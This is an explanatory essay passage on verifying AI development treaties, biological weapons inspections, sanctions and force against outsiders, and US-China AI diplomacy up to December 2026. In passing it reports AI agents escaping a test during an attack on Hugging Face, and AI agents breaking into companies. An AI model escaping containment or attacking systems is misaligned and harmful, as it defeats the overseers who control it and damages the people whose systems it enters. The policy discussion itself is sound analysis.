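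In a declared data centre, inspectors would need to know whether the chips are running an existing model or training a new one. Scher and colleagues expect this to require people on site at first, and tamper-resistant controls on the chips later. Training is becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary use because developers increasingly improve a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding its successes, and much of the computing involved looks like ordinary use. This kind of training also works over slow connections. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used it to train a 32-billion-parameter model on computers in scattered locations, so inspectors could not rely on slow cables alone to prevent training.

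Better training methods are the hardest thing to detect, because a researcher can memorize one and take it elsewhere. Interviews and whistleblowers may help, but a government could not be confident that a rival's researchers had stopped thinking about such methods. Scher and colleagues also warn that delay will make monitoring harder, as chips spread and more factories become able to make them.

Even when verification works, an inspector who can check a training run may also learn commercial or military secrets. Monitoring devices that reported only whether a rule had been broken would reduce this problem, but both sides would have to trust the devices. Neither the United States nor China would trust a chip designed and certified in the other country.

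### Why biology is harder to inspect

A biological weapon requires no rare component comparable to an AI chip. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon, a dangerous experiment fits in an ordinary laboratory, and a cheat can destroy a stock of bacteria before inspectors arrive and regrow it from a single vial. Counting quantities is therefore of little use for an organism that multiplies, though it works well for uranium.

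The United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. It argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its drug companies and defence laboratories. The first argument was largely right, but inspections that catch only some violations are still useful because they force cheats to run smaller, slower programmes. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would develop an AI system for verifying the convention. AI might help detect suspicious purchases or publications, but it cannot reveal what happens inside a laboratory that inspectors are not allowed to enter.

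Mirror bacteria may be an exception. Making one would probably take a decade of specialised work and large supplies of mirror-image molecules that few people need, so funders and suppliers could notice the attempt. Once made, a mirror bacterium would be as easy to hide and copy as any other bacterium.

### Sanctions and force against outsiders

Members of a treaty cannot give orders to outsiders, but they can refuse to trade with them, as the Montreal Protocol's members did. They may have to defend the refusal under world trade rules, which allow exceptions for security. The UN Security Council can bind every state, and in 2004 it ordered all of them to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. But any of its five permanent members, which include the two leading AI powers, can veto such an order.

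Withholding chips would put strong pressure on a medium-sized country but much less on China. *How the US and China are pursuing policies*, Mukherjee's column about late November's disputes over tariffs and minerals, describes a balance between American control of advanced chip design and Chinese control of mineral processing. Mukherjee cites the economists Fabio Natalucci and Alessandro Rebucci, who compare this balance to mutually assured destruction. Each side can hurt the other badly and expects retaliation if it does. That may deter both from abandoning a treaty, but it also gives a country that cheats a way to resist punishment.

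Chip sanctions can also undermine later verification. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there were few Chinese orders for the best Nvidia chip China is allowed to buy because Chinese firms are building their own supply chain. He thinks they are many years behind. If they catch up, chipmaking will no longer depend on a handful of companies outside China, a dependence that makes inspectors' work easier.

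Force has a worse record than some of its supporters think. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found, using Iraqi sources, that the bombing turned a hesitant effort into a secret and determined weapons programme. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could then no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. An attack on a data centre would destroy chips that take a long time to replace, but it might also lead the survivors to pursue their next project in secret.

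Attackers may also be wrong about the target. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of weapons it no longer had. MIRI's draft permits force on "credible evidence" of an ASI project, and a hidden data centre looks much the same whether it trains a dangerous model or serves a bank. A mistaken attack on a state with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war, which the treaty's supporters also fear.

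Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could restrain rivals without a treaty. A state that saw a rival approaching a dominant AI would disable the project, and because every state would expect this, none would try to build one. But deterrence works best when both sides recognise the same line, and nobody knows which training run to stop, a difficulty similar to the one in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. A treaty with inspections would at least let the two sides agree on a line before either decides to attack.

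### Diplomacy up to December 2026

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they talked again in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

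The visit still produced an agreement to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which match closely, except that the dialogue is on "Super Intelligence" in the American text and on AI in the Chinese text. Neither version limits development.

At the United Nations the same week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) adds that a UN-backed scientific panel described current safeguards as "unravelling" and that Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for international cooperation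 and common testing standards. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter rules. He complained that the speeches lacked practical measures.

Bessent set out modest aims for the dialogue on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

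Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. This extends a November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

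VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the new understanding is not in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major. Even a written version would be hard to verify, because the same weapon can wait for a human order or act without one, and a software update can switch it between the two after inspectors have left.

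On 20 November Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a significant change, but KJZZ found no details of what the guardrails would require or when negotiations would start. According to VOA, Trump had said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. The United States has not agreed to slow AI development, and Trump's two positions are compatible if the guardrails cover incidents and military use without restricting development.

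### Whether agreement has become likelier

The optimistic case starts with the change in Trump's language. In September he did not want new guardrails, and eight weeks later he promised some. In between, KJZZ reports, he replaced the White House's cyber director because of growing technology outages. Governments had already seen AI agents escape a test in the July attack on Hugging Face, which the UN panel cited. Such incidents raise leaders' estimates of *p*, and in the game above even a small rise can make restraint worthwhile.

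Fear has helped diplomacy before. Within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections, and both went on building weapons. The incident channel resembles the hotline, and the equivalent of the test ban might be a narrow rule that each side can check from outside, such as a limit on the very largest data centres.

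Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November, and VOA quotes one Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, who wants to pause advanced AI and ban ASI. But a treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, so Democrats could not approve one alone. An analyst quoted by CNA thinks the election result leaves Trump less able to deliver whatever he promises China.

The pessimistic case rests on what the American and Chinese governments did while they talked. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using, was for American laboratories to keep their lead. American officials are not yet treating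 recent AI discoveries in cryptography as an emergency. At a meeting with AI companies in early December, they repeated their view that the discoveries posed no immediate, widespread threat to security, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*.

Incidents can also strengthen the case for racing. A government that watches AI agents break into a company learns that they are dangerous, but also that they would be useful against an enemy, so the same event raises both *p* and *g*. Bessent's remarks show that an official can treat Chinese cyberattacks as a reason to stay ahead. An incident in which a system turned on the state that built it would more likely favour restraint, because it would show that being ahead gives no protection.

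Before the September summit, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but saw an opening for cooperation on the worst risks. Events since then fit that judgement. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. There they could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing and define what would count as a breach, without either country losing its place in the AI race.
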